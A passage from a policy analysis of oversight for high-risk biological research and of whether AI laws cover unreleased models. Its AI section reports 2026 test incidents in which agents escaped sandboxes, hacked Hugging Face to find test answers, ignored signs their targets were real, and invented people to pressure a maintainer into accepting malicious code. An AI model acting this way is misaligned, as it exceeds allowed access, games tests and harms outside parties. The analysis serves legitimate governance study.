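| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Each agency's own implementation guidance; university review committees and contacts; new funding terms |

The 90-day and 120-day deadlines have passed on either count. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published the review body's membership, the list of entities or the guidance for institutions. (The list may exist all the same, because the policy requires officials to publish it only "as appropriate".)

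According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects stay on hold until the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. Some of the tuberculosis researchers have therefore been waiting since the summer of 2025 to learn whether their work is considered dangerous.

### Would Congress go further?

The most developed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which Republican Rand Paul introduced with Democrat Gary Peters. It would create an independent agency with a nine-member board made up of an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. All but the director would come from outside government. Federal agencies could fund high-risk research only if a majority of the board approved. The board's decisions would be binding, and it could demand agency records,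 including classified ones, according to the Office of Senator Rand Paul's *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025).

This is a better way to decide than the 2026 policy's, because the funder could not overrule the board. The bill also defines more precisely what needs a review. It covers named pathogens, such as Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and most influenza A viruses other than ordinary seasonal flu, and any other pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease. The board could extend the list. Tuberculosis is not on it, so many of the paused projects would probably not need the board's approval. But the bill does not ban any category of experiment outright, so NIH could pay for the ferret study if five of the board's nine members voted for it.

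Like the policy, the bill applies only to federal funding. GAO notes that another Senate bill, from February 2025, would go further by denying federal research grants to any institution that does gain-of-function research on certain pathogens. A university could then lose its grants for doing such research with private money, but a company without grants would have none to lose. A House bill, H.R. 4729, would write the 2025 executive order into law, so a later president could not cancel it alone.

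None of these bills seems close to passing. A Senate committee approved the Risky Research Review Act by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025. The committee had also approved it in the previous Congress, by 8 to 1, but the full Senate never voted on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). As of June 2026, Congress Docket, a bill tracker, showed no action since the bill went on the Senate's calendar in September 2025. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

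## What international rules for biological research have been proposed?

Proposals for international rules range from a world treaty with its own regulator and court to a standard form that scientists would submit with their papers. Grant Wilson's treaty, proposed in 2013, is the most ambitious. Most later proposals are more modest, and governments could adopt many of them through existing treaties and organisations. They are also weaker, because almost all of them let a government decide whether or when outsiders visit its laboratories.

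### Wilson's treaty

Wilson wanted one treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, partly because he expected the three fields to merge. He considered amending existing treaties but thought they would have to change beyond recognition.

A body of experts would run the system, with powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its members would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society. The body could require permits, write laboratory safety rules, ban a technology and punish violators even if they had done no harm. It would have to invite public comment before any major decision that was not urgent. Governments could overrule it by a majority or two-thirds vote.

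The least controversial part of the plan would require scientists to train in the risks of their own field. According to *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a panel of experts ranked awareness, education and staff training as the most effective way to improve biosecurity worldwide, although they did not fully agree.

Scientists would also answer to professional bodies modelled on American bar associations, which lawyers must join to practise. These bodies would enforce a code of conduct and require members to report colleagues who broke it. Such a duty might have helped at Pirbright, where people knew the drains were bad but nobody repaired them. But a bar association has power only because practising law without a licence is illegal, so governments would have to make some research illegal for non-members. That is reasonable for people who handle the most dangerous pathogens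 (Canada already requires them to have security clearances) but excessive for biologists in general.

The proposed rules would apply regardless of who funded the research, which would close the gap in American oversight for companies that take no federal money. Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would register internationally, give notice of certain experiments and open their records to international inspectors. Laboratories holding the most dangerous engineered pathogens would have to meet BSL-4 standards, which Canada already required for laboratory-made H5 flu viruses when Wilson wrote. However, stricter containment does little when staff mistake dangerous material for harmless material, as happened at the CDC in 2014.

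Each government would also have to limit the number of dangerous laboratories to what its regulators could oversee. This would be more flexible than a fixed quota because a country could build more laboratories if it hired more inspectors. A laboratory that broke the safety rules would face a substantial fine, and a government that had regulated it badly would pay for any significant damage.

Two further controls would deal with misuse. DNA synthesisers, the machines that build genetic material to order, would need licences and electronic locators, and manufacturers would program them not to make dangerous sequences. Wilson took this idea from the Harvard biologist George Church. Reviewers could make scientists remove sensitive details from a paper, but not stop them from publishing the rest.

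Wilson did not trust ordinary courts to judge remote scientific dangers. American judges often ask whether expert evidence is testable and whether scientists generally accept it, and evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened tends to fail both tests. He proposed either national "science courts", which would have to consider minority scientific opinion, or an international court open to citizens. For some activities, the developer would have to prove that the risk was acceptable. These courts would have given the Large Hadron Collider's critics a proper hearing, but the critics could also have used them to delay a machine that was almost certainly safe.

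### Why would a country join?

Wilson argues mainly that a treaty would keep a country's industries from losing out to competitors with laxer rules. This gives a government a reason to want other countries in the treaty, but a weaker reason to join it, because the government benefits from their caution whether or not it joins.

Baum and Wilson suggested sanctions for countries that broke the rules. They admitted that governments are tired of treaties and that poorer countries do not want to spend more on carrying them out, but hoped that public pressure or an imminent catastrophe might create the political will. COVID-19 was a fair test of that hope, and it led only to a loose duty in the Pandemic Agreement to plan for laboratory risks.

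Countries would find Wilson's voting rule especially hard to accept. The experts could propose extending the treaty to a new technology, and a majority or two-thirds of members could make the change binding on all of them. Wilson borrowed the rule from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which lets two-thirds of its members tighten limits on chemicals it already controls. Agreeing in advance to let other countries regulate whole new fields of research is a much larger commitment.

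Baum and Wilson also described a slower route, in which governments start with soft law and turn it into a treaty when they are ready. They conceded that soft law might not be strong enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Inspections by appointment

The most detailed later plan is the European Commission's *Preventing inadvertent laboratory release of pathogens* (2022), which appeared while governments were negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. It contains draft articles but states explicitly that it is not a negotiating position.

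Under the draft, member governments would decide together which pathogens and laboratories to cover, perhaps only those doing gain-of-function work. Each government would then declare its public and private laboratories and the safety measures at each, apply agreed minimum standards, and explain any significant departure from them. Governments would have to immediately report any accident that might have released a listed pathogen, and the agreement's secretariat would warn the other members and offer help. The secretariat would also visit laboratories periodically, but only on dates and with a team that the host government had accepted.

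WHO's inspections of the two smallpox laboratories show what international inspectors might examine. They take place every two years and cover 16 subjects, including the pathogen inventory, staff competence, accident investigations, decontamination and security. One laboratory is in Russia and the other is in the United States, and the team inspecting one often includes people from the other. WHO publishes the reports after removing sensitive details. An announced visit could find a cracked drain or an untrained worker, but would probably miss unsafe habits that staff could avoid during the week of the inspection.

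Rules on animal diseases also provide precedents. Since governments declared the cattle disease rinderpest eradicated in 2011, two international organisations have approved and inspected the few laboratories that keep the virus, and they must also approve research on it. A European body with 39 member countries has binding safety standards for laboratories that handle foot-and-mouth virus. It first drew them up in 1985, but they did not prevent the Pirbright leak in 2007.

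The draft requires less of governments than Wilson's treaty and offers them technical help in return, help that matters most to countries with new laboratories and few trained staff. The Biological Weapons Convention also promises cooperation, but *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that each country interprets that promise for itself. The final Pandemic Agreement included neither the standards nor the visits, but members could still add them in a protocol once the agreement is in force.

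### Reporting accidents

In June 2025, a month after governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement, the epidemiologist Adejare Atanda criticised it for barely mentioning laboratories. His RAND commentary, *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025), proposes compulsory reporting of laboratory accidents, modelled on the International Health Regulations. Those regulations already cover accidents that could cause an international outbreak, but Atanda's scheme would be dedicated to laboratories. Every two years, outside experts would assess countries that volunteered. He also wants BSL-4 laboratories built away from large cities, though he acknowledges that moving existing ones would be expensive and that remote sites may struggle to recruit.

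The World Health Assembly would have to adopt the reporting scheme. WHO's constitution allows the Assembly to pass regulations against the international spread of disease, and these bind every member that does not opt out in time. This is much faster than waiting for dozens of countries to ratify a treaty. The United States has left WHO, so it would not be bound unless it chose to join.

Better reporting would help establish how often accidents happen. But WHO would depend on governments for reports, governments would depend on laboratories, and the Belgian survey suggests that many infections would still go unreported. Honest reporting may also make a country's laboratories look more dangerous than those of a neighbour that reports nothing.

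*Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (Decroly, Berche and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure platform where laboratories can share accidents and near misses. INTERCEPTOR, a project that links dozens of high-containment laboratories, has begun work on one. Laboratories would probably disclose more on such a platform than they would in public. But a neighbouring country might learn nothing from it, so it should supplement compulsory reports of dangerous releases, not replace them.

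### A register and visits from other regulators

No official world register of high-containment laboratories exists, so researchers at King's College London had to compile their own. They want an international system to register and oversee the laboratories doing the riskiest work. WHO could inspect these laboratories itself, as it does for smallpox, or organise visits by teams of experts. The researchers find a single powerful authority attractive in theory, but think it would be slow to create and might not succeed.

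One interim proposal is to use the annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. The forms could ask about enhanced BSL-3 laboratories, where much of the work on dangerous bird flu takes place, and about compliance with ISO 35001, the voluntary standard for managing biological risk. This would be inexpensive, but it would reveal little unless governments published their answers. Of the 20 countries that have working BSL-4 laboratories and submitted declarations, only nine made them public.

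King's College London also proposes starting with a small group of willing countries. Biosafety regulators from 11 countries already have a network, and they could check one another's laboratories against ISO 35001. The reviewers would look at a laboratory's management, policies and daily practice, and would suggest improvements without punishing it. Donor countries could give poorer laboratories a reason to take part by paying for them to adopt the standard. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* describes a similar idea, in which foreign experts would review a country's rules on dual-use research.

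A small group of countries can agree quickly, but it may leave out the countries that most worry its members. In 2023 neither China nor Russia belonged to any of the seven networks that King's College London tracked. Interest in ISO 35001 is also weak so far. According to RAND, none of the BSL-4 laboratories in the King's inventory had signed up to it.

### Funders, journals and insurers

Decroly and colleagues want funders and journals to act without waiting for governments. Funders would pay for dangerous work only if the laboratory managed its risks properly, and journals would reject papers from laboratories that didn't, even if the work was legal where it took place. Both could require a standard ten-section report on each experiment in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, covering matters such as the type of work and the safety and security practices used.

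This could work well for university scientists, who need grants and publications, but it would have much less influence on a company that pays for its own research and keeps the results secret. Journals also act too late to prevent a particular accident, though the prospect of rejection may deter carelessness.

Decroly and colleagues also propose a "biological black box" for laboratories, named after an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store risk assessments, the genetic sequences of the laboratory's pathogens and sequencing data from samples of the work environment. After an outbreak, investigators could compare the virus with these records. Such records might have settled the argument over the 1977 influenza, but only if investigators could read them without the host government's permission. The proposal does not specify who would control access.

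Better evidence would also make it easier to sue laboratories. Under strict liability, a laboratory would pay for the harm it caused even if nobody had been careless. Nuclear treaties already impose this rule on power plant operators and require them to carry insurance. If pathogen laboratories had to buy insurance too, insurers could demand inspections and charge careless laboratories more.

Nobody knows what to charge for this insurance. Suppose a policy pays $1 million for each death. The lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, implies an annual premium of $2 billion per laboratory. Fouchier's estimate of one spreading infection in 33 billion years implies a premium of about $500, even if the resulting pandemic would kill 17 million people. No insurer could pay the $17 trillion owed after such a pandemic, so governments would have to cover most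 of it. Insurance is better suited to accidents on the scale of the Pirbright leak.

### Mirror organisms

Mirror organisms are the newest subject of international proposals. At the end of 2024, an international group of scientists warned that these organisms could threaten humanity's existence, Tom Ireland writes in *Danger in the mirror* (2026). Experts think building one would take another 10 to 30 years, according to BBC Science Focus.

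The proposals differ mainly in how soon they would involve governments. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, would begin with an international code of conduct and promises by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria, then move to stronger government action. According to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life as we know* (2026), the WHO called in February 2026 for clear limits on self-replicating mirror organisms that would leave scientists free to study mirror molecules. A month later, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers urged governments to create a global forum on the subject, ECOticias reports.

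A ban on mirror organisms should be easier to agree on than one on bird flu research, because there are so few existing projects to stop. Enforcement is harder to plan, since inspectors have no mirror laboratory to visit, and by the time one exists it may be too late. NTI's *Risky Business* therefore recommends that scientists and security experts first define which technical advances would bring a mirror organism within reach. Funders could then refuse to pay for those steps.

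### Which proposals need a new treaty?

Some lawyers and analysts hope to apply the Biological Weapons Convention more broadly without amending it. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) proposes judging a country's compliance partly on signs of negligence, poor containment, weak oversight by managers and lack of transparency. An unexplained stock of a dangerous virus could reasonably count as evidence of a weapons programme. Poor containment is much weaker evidence, because many peaceful laboratories are careless. A government could also use accusations of poor containment to harass a rival. The convention's members would need to agree on this interpretation before it could support a general safety rule.

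The table compares the main proposals. The last column gives the most plausible reason for a government to accept each one.

| Proposal | New treaty needed? | Who would enforce it | What outsiders could see | Why a government might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's treaty | Yes | A body of experts and courts | Laboratories and their records | Competitors face the same rules |
| European Commission's draft articles | No, but a protocol to the Pandemic Agreement | Other members, using reports | Declared laboratories, on agreed dates | Technical help |
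| Compulsory accident reports | No, WHO regulations would do | WHO, without penalties | Written reports | Early warning of accidents abroad |
| International register with compulsory inspections | Probably | WHO | Registered laboratories | Reassurance about rivals' laboratories |
| Checks against ISO 35001 | No | Nobody; reviewers advise | A volunteer laboratory's practices | Money and expertise |
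| Fuller weapons-convention declarations | No | Other members | Written answers | Protection against false accusations |
| Conditions set by funders and journals | No | Funders and editors | A report on each experiment | No government has to agree |
| Strict liability and insurance | Only for claims between countries | Courts and insurers | Whatever the insurer demands | Compensation for accidents abroad |
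| Code against mirror organisms | No | Funders and research institutions | Grant proposals | Almost no existing work to give up |

### Lerner's case for national control

Craig Lerner opposes any global control of catastrophic risks. Lerner worries about groupthink and weak accountability, and also doubts that such control can work. Lerner argues that countries with the most to gain from a technology will not hand control of it to an international body, and that voluntary codes will fail because scientists will not give up pioneering experiments that could make them rich or famous. In Lerner's view, officials would need intrusive powers of investigation to police cheap experiments by small groups.

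He is inconsistent about voluntary codes, since he later recommends guidelines like Asilomar's for AI researchers, who might accept them to avoid harsher laws. His worry about surveillance is sounder. Baum and Wilson share it and concede that a system able to watch every researcher might lead to a catastrophe. But international rules could be enforced without watching everyone. BSL-4 laboratories are expensive and nearly all of them have websites, so inspectors could find them. Inspectors would still miss cheap projects in ordinary laboratories, such as the rebuilding of horsepox virus.

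Lerner also argues that separate national efforts provide useful redundancy. If ten independent teams each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. This is a good reason to let many countries search for a vaccine in their own ways. The same arithmetic supports his opponents when it is applied to accidents. A single escape of a pandemic virus can start a pandemic, and there is a 65 percent chance of at least one escape if ten countries each run a 10 percent risk.

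National rivalry also has benefits and risks. Lerner credits it with the moon landing, while Wilson fears that countries racing to develop a technology will sacrifice safety for speed.

Lerner is right that voters can remove a national government more easily than an international official. This is a serious objection to Wilson's voting rule, which could impose regulations on a country whose voters had rejected them, but a weak one to visits that the host government has agreed to. National accountability is also incomplete, because most victims of a pandemic would have no vote in the country where it began.

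Baum and Wilson want every country to join, since dangerous work could move to any that stayed out. Lerner's doubts about feasibility would be close to decisive if an agreement needed every country, but a partial one would still help. Most scientists cannot easily move a high-containment laboratory, and each laboratory that becomes safer reduces the total risk, whatever the others do. In 2023 Europe and North America had 75 of the 106 working BSL-4 and enhanced BSL-3 laboratories that King's College London had found, so an agreement among a fairly small number of governments could have covered most of them. It would cover a smaller share each year, because most new BSL-4 laboratories are being built in Asia.

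## Does any law reach AI research before a model is released?

A few laws reach AI research before a model is released, but none clearly sets safety rules for the tests that AI companies run on unreleased models. California requires the largest developers to manage the risks of models they use only in-house. The EU's AI Act exempts most research before a model goes on sale. Officials and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies when a model under test attacks someone outside the company, a question that was hypothetical until the summer of 2026.

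### The accidents of summer 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. During training, some of the agents (copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own) found ways to reach the internet, although OpenAI had not given them access. An internal team noticed in late May. But the people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not yet understand what the agents were doing, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI repaired the affected system and went back to testing how well its models could hack, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off.

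Within days the agents were online again. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring triggered an alert three days later. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model, which OpenAI (2026) described as an internal prototype and has since deactivated. As at Pirbright, some staff had seen part of the problem weeks earlier.

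OpenAI's disclosure prompted its rival Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the break-ins.

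When the three models saw signs that their targets were real, the oldest carried on and the newest stopped. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In a later review, however, it found that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to complete a task. Closing the connection would have prevented these break-ins, but it would not correct either tendency.

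In the third case, a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Seventeen of these came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

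Only OpenAI's models broke through a barrier. Anthropic's used a connection that nobody knew was open, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to make the test realistic. A rule that applied only when a model escaped from a sandbox would therefore miss two of the three cases. A better rule would cover the test environment itself, which AISI (2026) now thinks must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

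### What the EU's AI Act exempts

The AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the EU. Most of its duties depend on one of two events. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, explain both. A developer "places on the market" a model or system when it first makes it available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A developer "puts into service" a system by supplying it for first use, and its own use in the EU counts. (A system is a model combined with other parts, such as a user interface.)

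One of the EU AI Act's two main exemptions for research, Article 2(6), excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university group that trains a model to study proteins, and uses it for nothing else, is outside the Act. A company that expects its research to improve a product will find it harder to meet the "sole purpose" test.

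Article 2(8) matters more to companies. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, whatever the motive for the research. The reason, according to Recital 25 in the Act's introductory explanation, is that the law should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research and development (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

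Suppose a Californian company finishes training a model in January, starts using it in-house to write software in March, and puts it on sale in Europe in September. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts tests in February, and the Act applies from September. Whether it applies between March and September is disputed, because it is unclear whether in-house use counts as putting anything into service.

The Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, but excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", according to Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*. So a prototype like OpenAI's may escape the duties on general-purpose models even if the exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't apply.

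Two qualifications in Article 2(8) narrow the gap a little. In the text that the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, exempt research must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose. It does not easily describe a model accidentally breaking into a real company's systems, although one could argue that such a model is being tested in the real world.

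Wernick and Meding have the opposite worry, that the Act covers too much research. Academics usually publish their models with their papers, and uploading a model to a public site might count as placing it on the market, although what makes an activity "commercial" is unclear. Because the market is the trigger, a university that shares a modest model could have legal duties while a company that keeps a far more capable one to itself has none, which is a strange result for a law about risk.

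### Duties on the most capable models

The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A model falls into this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier developers pass. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land, so the duty can arise before training ends.

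Under Article 55, which contains the main obligations, the developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission counts loss of control over a model among these risks. The developer must also protect the model from theft or tampering and report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so the theft of some test data from Hugging Face may not qualify.

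The best argument for applying the Act to research rests on Article 55, which covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A Commission consultation document (hosted by Open Future, 2025) describes the duties as running "throughout the lifecycle of the model", and the Commission's guidelines count that lifecycle from the main training run. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding, and a court could read the Act differently.

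The law covers risks from development but also exempts development. These two provisions are compatible if selling a model makes the developer answerable for how it managed the risks from the beginning. On this reading, the Californian company could test as it liked in February, but by September it would need to show that it had assessed and reduced the dangers along the way. The reading works badly for a model that never goes on sale, such as OpenAI's prototype, because the duties would never begin, however dangerous the model was.

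### Did the Act apply to the Hugging Face break-in?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He added that the Act's drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to call an escaped agent "put into service". The European Commission's website supports him on the general rule, listing research and prototyping before release among the exemptions.

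An unnamed Commission official described the exemption more narrowly to Euronews, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, "the AI Act becomes enforceable". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

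Scannell has the stronger argument about the prototype. Article 2(8) depends on whether the developer has sold the model or put it into use, not on where an accident causes damage. The official's rule would be sensible, but the legislators did not write it. A separate clause covers systems outside Europe whose output people use in the EU, but the victim of a hack hardly counts as using that output.

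Besides the prototype, the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already OpenAI's latest publicly available model, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). OpenAI's August report says that Sol agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was on sale in the EU by then, Article 2(8) no longer exempted tests on it. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards than the one it sold, but that reply is weak if the two versions are the same model at different points in its lifecycle, as the Commission's guidelines suggest. For Anthropic, the exemption likewise depends on whether each Claude model was on the EU market on the day of the break-in.

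According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission likens such an incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is apt, but it shows a weakness in the AI Act. The EU's contained-use directive imposes duties before a laboratory starts work with a modified virus, whereas the AI Act, on the official's account, begins to apply only after the equivalent of an escape.

The exemption can also be defended, because companies may test less or keep quiet about what they find if testing could lead to large fines. The AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed accidents that outsiders might never have traced to them. But the Act could protect people who report accidents, as Canada's pathogen law does, without exempting the tests.

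### The Commission's investigation

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after all the break-ins had happened. The companies may therefore argue that the office cannot fine them for earlier conduct, although the duties on new general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A biosafety inspector would ask similar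 questions, but nobody asked them about AI until after the accidents.

The European Commission says it also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that the advisers were worried about poor security at leading companies and thought many incidents might go unreported. If so, AI has the same under-reporting problem as biology. Anthropic found its own cases only because it searched for them.

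Formal proceedings had not opened as of 6 December 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that they could begin that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory relies on Article 55 and is stronger than the idea that an escape makes the Act apply, because it concerns what the companies should have done beforehand. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

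Other laws apply in the meantime, but mostly after harm has occurred. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hacking laws usually require that someone knowingly gained access, and no one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents. It can punish a company that misleads customers about safety, but it does not set standards for sandboxes.

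### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release in 2023. Some models are never released. Pistillo worries most about companies using their best models for AI research, where they help design and train more capable successors. If staff cannot follow what a model is doing, its faults could pass to its successor before anyone outside the company has seen either model.

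Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal deployment, and gives arguments on both sides. The simplest argument that it does is that the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a developer's own use. A company whose engineers rely on a model every day has gone beyond testing it. If some of those engineers work in Dublin, the company is also using the model in the EU.

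Under this argument, the Act covers a company but requires little of it. The heaviest duties on AI systems apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring staff or running critical infrastructure, and writing software for AI research is not on the list. To require a company to assess systemic risk, a regulator would need to show that the company had placed the model on the market.

The Commission has tried to close this gap by interpretation. Its guidance treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs part of a chatbot sold in France would probably meet this test even if customers never dealt with it directly, but a model that only helps to design next year's chatbot might not. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant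 obligations. This supports the Commission's interpretation, but a recital can only guide how courts read the articles and cannot create a duty that the articles lack.

A company could still claim an exemption, arguing under Article 2(6) that its internal model exists only for scientific research, or under Article 2(8) that everything it does before release is development. Both arguments weaken as the company uses the model for longer and more widely, because that use looks less like research. The first is hard to sustain for a model that also writes the company's commercial software. The second is more plausible for a prototype in a sandbox than for a model on which hundreds of employees depend.

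Frontier developers have already partly accepted this point. Their safety policies include thresholds for models that can automate AI research. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also lists that ability as a source of systemic risk. The code can guide companies that want to act carefully, but it does not settle whether the Act binds the rest.

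### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activity could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention is better drafted than the AI Act on this point. It covers tests based on the harm they could do, so the duty can begin before an accident happens. For example, a hacking test with a live internet connection could be covered because it could expose strangers' private data, and privacy is a human right. An experiment that could only damage the company's own machines would stay exempt.

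The convention will probably change little for laboratories. It binds only the countries that ratify it and leaves them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. It has no inspectors and sets no technical standard for test environments. Like Article 8(g) of the Convention on Biological Diversity, it requires governments to manage a risk but lets them choose how.

### California and New York

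California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a law that applies before release. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other things, the security of unreleased models and how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of" its frontier models (quoted in Pistillo). The company sends the state's emergency office summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

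The company writes the framework itself, so a weak one can still be lawful. The state does not license training runs or inspect laboratories, but it can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking the company's own published rules. Such a fine is small for a frontier developer, and the public embarrassment might well hurt it more.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, which the Hugging Face break-in did not. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking,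 though not against OpenAI's own controls, so one could argue either way about whether the break-in counts. The definition should be broader, because it leaves room for doubt about the best-known accident in the field. Canada's requirement that licence holders report any suspected release or infection is better because it applies before anyone is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law closely. For research accidents, the main difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. Faster notice would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face was investigating an attack without knowing where it came from. But a shorter deadline helps a victim only if the company notices the incident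 and the state passes the warning on.

### The White House commitments

No US federal statute sets safety rules for AI research. Six companies have instead made voluntary promises under an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House announced in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

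The companies will therefore have auditors a month before there are agreed standards to audit against, but what the standards cover matters more than the timing. An auditor could catch the kind of open connection that Anthropic missed if the standards cover sandboxes, internet access and the monitoring of agents. If they cover only release decisions, a company could pass its audit and still have accidents like those of 2026. The commitments are also weaker than even a funding condition, because a company that breaks them has no grant to lose.

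The table shows how far each instrument applies at each stage. "Disputed" means that officials or lawyers disagree, or that the text supports more than one reading.

| Instrument | Training | Testing before release | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed; the developer must notify the Commission of very large models | Mostly exempt; disputed if a model causes harm outside | Disputed; stronger case if the use supports a product sold in the EU | Yes |
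| Council of Europe convention, in countries that ratify it | Only if it could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law | Only if it could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law | Disputed; depends on whether staff use counts as "available for use" | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Partly; security of unreleased models | Partly; reports of the gravest incidents | Yes; risk assessments and summaries to the state | Yes |
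| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California, with reports in 72 hours | Much as in California | Yes |
| White House commitments of 2026 | Voluntary; depends on the standards due in January 2027 | Voluntary; depends on the standards | Voluntary; depends on the standards | Voluntary; depends on the standards |

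## What rules for AI research have been proposed, and does the comparison with biology hold?

Proposals for AI research range from safety levels that a company sets for itself to a treaty that would ban some research worldwide. They differ mainly in what triggers them, which may be a model's abilities, the amount of computing used to train it, a grant application or an accident. The comparison with pathogen laboratories holds well for containment, since a company testing a dangerous model needs something like sealed rooms, inspections and accident reports. It helps less in deciding which models to allow, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be before training it.

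### Safety levels

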